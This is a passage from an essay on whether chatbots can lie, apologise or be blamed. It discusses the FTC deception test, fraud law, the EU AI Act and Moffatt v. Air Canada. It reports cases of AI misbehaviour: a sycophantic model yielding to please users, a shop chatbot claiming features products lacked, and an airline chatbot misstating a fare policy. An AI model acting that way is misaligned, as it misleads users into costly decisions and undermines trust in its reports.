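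Blame depends on more than the harm done. We resent a friend who lies about a train time, but not usually one who misreads the timetable, although we miss the train either way. If a chatbot can't be responsible for anything, resenting it is a mistake, and the proper target is whoever could have prevented the harm. Who that is, and how much blame they deserve, depends on what they knew and what they could have tested. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, blame the design when a system claims emotions or a self that it doesn't have, whether or not the designer meant to deceive anyone. That shows what to change in the design, but not how much the designer is to blame. A designer who added "I'm so sorry" out of politeness is less to blame than one who added it to stop customers from asking for refunds.

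Apology shows most clearly why it matters who or what acted. Magnus and colleagues start with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind. Its twelve features include admitting what happened, accepting responsibility, recognising the victim as a moral agent, feeling regret, and promising to reform and make amends. Smith treats these as an ideal that real apologies may fall short of. At the other extreme is the recording that apologises for the delay while you wait for your bank to answer. It acknowledges the delay to the person waiting, but does little else.

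Falling short of the ideal doesn't show that chatbots can't apologise at all, so Magnus and colleagues give further arguments. One is that an apology is performative, meaning that saying it in the right circumstances does something, as an umpire's call does. Even a chatbot that could make assertions might lack the standing to do this. Another is that an apologiser must think of herself as the one who did wrong. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that *he* is angry, not that you are. Magnus and colleagues argue that learning to write "I" from other people's uses of it doesn't give a chatbot beliefs about itself.

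They also consider whether a user could make believe that the chatbot is apologising, as Mallory thinks users make believe that it asserts things. A user can learn something about Australia by pretending that a chatbot has asserted that Canberra is its capital, but would learn only about an imagined character by pretending that the chatbot is sorry. Magnus and colleagues allow, however, that if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, its apologies would carry useful information about its answers.

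Finally, they argue that apologies repair relationships between moral agents, each of whom recognises the other as one. They say this immediately rules out chatbots, which have neither beliefs nor intentions. That conclusion is premature, because whether models have beliefs is still disputed. They argue more convincingly that many chatbots can't cultivate a relationship or keep a resolution, because they retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Newer products often do remember, which weakens this point, but most models' parameters stay fixed while people use them. If such a model promises one user never to agree about Sydney again, that changes nothing for the next user. The developer can change how the model responds to the next user by retraining it.

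For that reason, Magnus and colleagues think users should know who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures. An elaborate apology from the chatbot may satisfy a user who would otherwise have complained to the company, which could have compensated them or fixed the fault. Measuring the user's satisfaction afterwards would make the apology look like a success.

Whether someone lied also affects how widely you should distrust them. If your accountant gets one tax rule wrong by mistake, you might check what she tells you about other tax rules, but if she lied about it, you would doubt her on everything she had a reason to lie about. Similarly, a user who thinks the model gave way to please them should also be suspicious of its verdict on the business plan. If the model just lacked a fact, the error gives little reason to doubt its praise. As with prediction, the user needs to know what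 caused the reply but doesn't need to know whether to call it a lie. Feeling betrayed is different, because a model can betray a user only if it is capable of loyalty.

### What the law asks

Courts and regulators have to act on false statements whether or not philosophers agree about them, so their tests are a useful guide to what effects can settle. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement, it looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about a product (FTC, 1983). The test doesn't require intent. An appeals court applied the same test to a phone-card company and noted that the company had no basis for its claims (Justia).

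Disagreement among users was a problem for the usage claim, but it isn't for this test. The FTC counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even when most people understand it correctly. A seller of Danish pastry isn't liable just because a few people think it all comes from Denmark. But if a seller targets a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, which could matter for chatbots with a small notice saying they make mistakes.

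In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the shop assistant claimed that products had features they lacked. It would be a fairly clear case if a real shop used it. The reply about Sydney probably wouldn't be, since a wrong answer about a capital city rarely affects what anyone buys. An advertisement that called the chatbot reliable would be easier to complain about.

The law can also treat a sales method as deceptive even when customers end up satisfied. In *Spiegel, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1974), the Seventh Circuit considered conditional offers, such as a "free trial", that a seller presented as unconditional. The court rejected the argument that such methods are acceptable if buyers end up liking the product, and quoted an earlier ruling that "deception itself is the evil the statute is designed to prevent."

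A seller's state of mind matters again when the seller gives an opinion, because the FTC may act against an opinion that is "not honestly held". If a company's chatbot calls a business plan brilliant, we would have to ask whose honest opinion that was meant to be. The FTC can avoid this question, because it may also act if an opinion misrepresents its basis or if people reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It could act on either ground against a company that advertised expert assessments of business plans but supplied praise that hardly depended on the plan.

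Fraud is different, because it depends on what the speaker knew or believed. In the classic English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors honestly thought was a formality, and the consent never came. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true, which is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit.

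If a court applied these words to a chatbot with no beliefs, every false statement the chatbot made would be one it didn't believe. In practice, the court would look at what people at the company knew. Executives who knew their chatbot was inventing refund rules and left it running because it sold tickets might well be liable. An invented rule that nobody at the company knew about would be much harder to treat as fraud.

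US consumer law also sets a higher standard for some purposes. TechFreedom's *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), from a think tank that wanted to keep the standard, points out that one of the FTC's routes to recovering money requires conduct that was "dishonest or fraudulent". So the agency can order a company to stop on weaker grounds than it needs to make the company pay through that route.

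The ban on manipulative AI in the European Union's AI Act depends on both a system's methods and its effects. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

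Despite the word "purposefully", the article may not require an intention to deceive. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective *or effect* of deceiving people and influencing what they do. One example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pass itself off as a friend or relative. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could read the article more narrowly. Even on the broad reading, a harmful effect isn't enough without a prohibited technique, and the reply about Sydney wouldn't meet the requirement of significant harm.

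A dispute over a chatbot's false statement can end without anyone asking what the chatbot believed, as in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024). On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt used the airline's chatbot. It said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but didn't get the reduction.

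Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading representation, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. The customer, Moffatt, didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because nothing showed that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

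Effects alone didn't decide this case either. If Air Canada had taken every reasonable precaution, Moffatt's loss would have been the same, but there would have been no negligence. Only the chatbot's state of mind was irrelevant. The case also shows that a company can do things its chatbot can't. An employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. In Smith's terms, the employee admitted the facts and promised some reform. Moffatt had to go to the tribunal for most of the redress.

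MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, would make this a general rule. He argues that because chatbots can't be responsible for what they do, a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. The rule works well for negligence and malpractice, where a court compares the advice with what a competent professional would have said, but less well for fraud, where a human adviser's liability depends on what he believed. To apply the rule to the reply about Sydney, a court would have to imagine a human saying the same words and choose whether to imagine him lying or mistaken.

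### When are effects enough?

The table takes "effects" to include what people come to believe and do, as well as any loss they suffer.

| Purpose | Do effects suffice? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often a chatbot leaves people misinformed | Yes | Nothing about the model's mind, though researchers need to know the right answers |
| Deciding to withdraw a harmful update | Usually | Whether the replacement is likely to be better |
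| Calling a reply sycophantic in the AI researchers' sense | No | What agreement or praise was warranted; no motive is needed |
| Stopping a deceptive business practice under the FTC's test | Largely; a likely effect is enough | Whether reasonable consumers would be misled about something material; for some opinions, whether they are honestly held |
| Applying the EU's ban on harmful manipulation | No, though an effect can stand in for an objective | Whether the system used a prohibited kind of technique |
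| Compensating someone for negligent misrepresentation | No | Whether the company took reasonable care and the customer's reliance was reasonable |
| Proving fraud | No | What a responsible person knew, believed or was reckless about |
| Predicting what a model will do in a new setting | Only if the setting is much like earlier ones | What the model represents and what drives its replies; a quasi-belief is enough |
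| Choosing how to retrain a model | Not reliably | Whether it lacks the right answer, hides it or gives users too much weight |
| Blaming a company or its staff | No | What they intended, knew or could have prevented |
| Blaming a chatbot or accepting its apology | No | Whether it is a moral agent that can take responsibility |
| Saying that a chatbot literally lied | No | Whether it believed otherwise, and whether it intended to deceive or was answerable for what it said |
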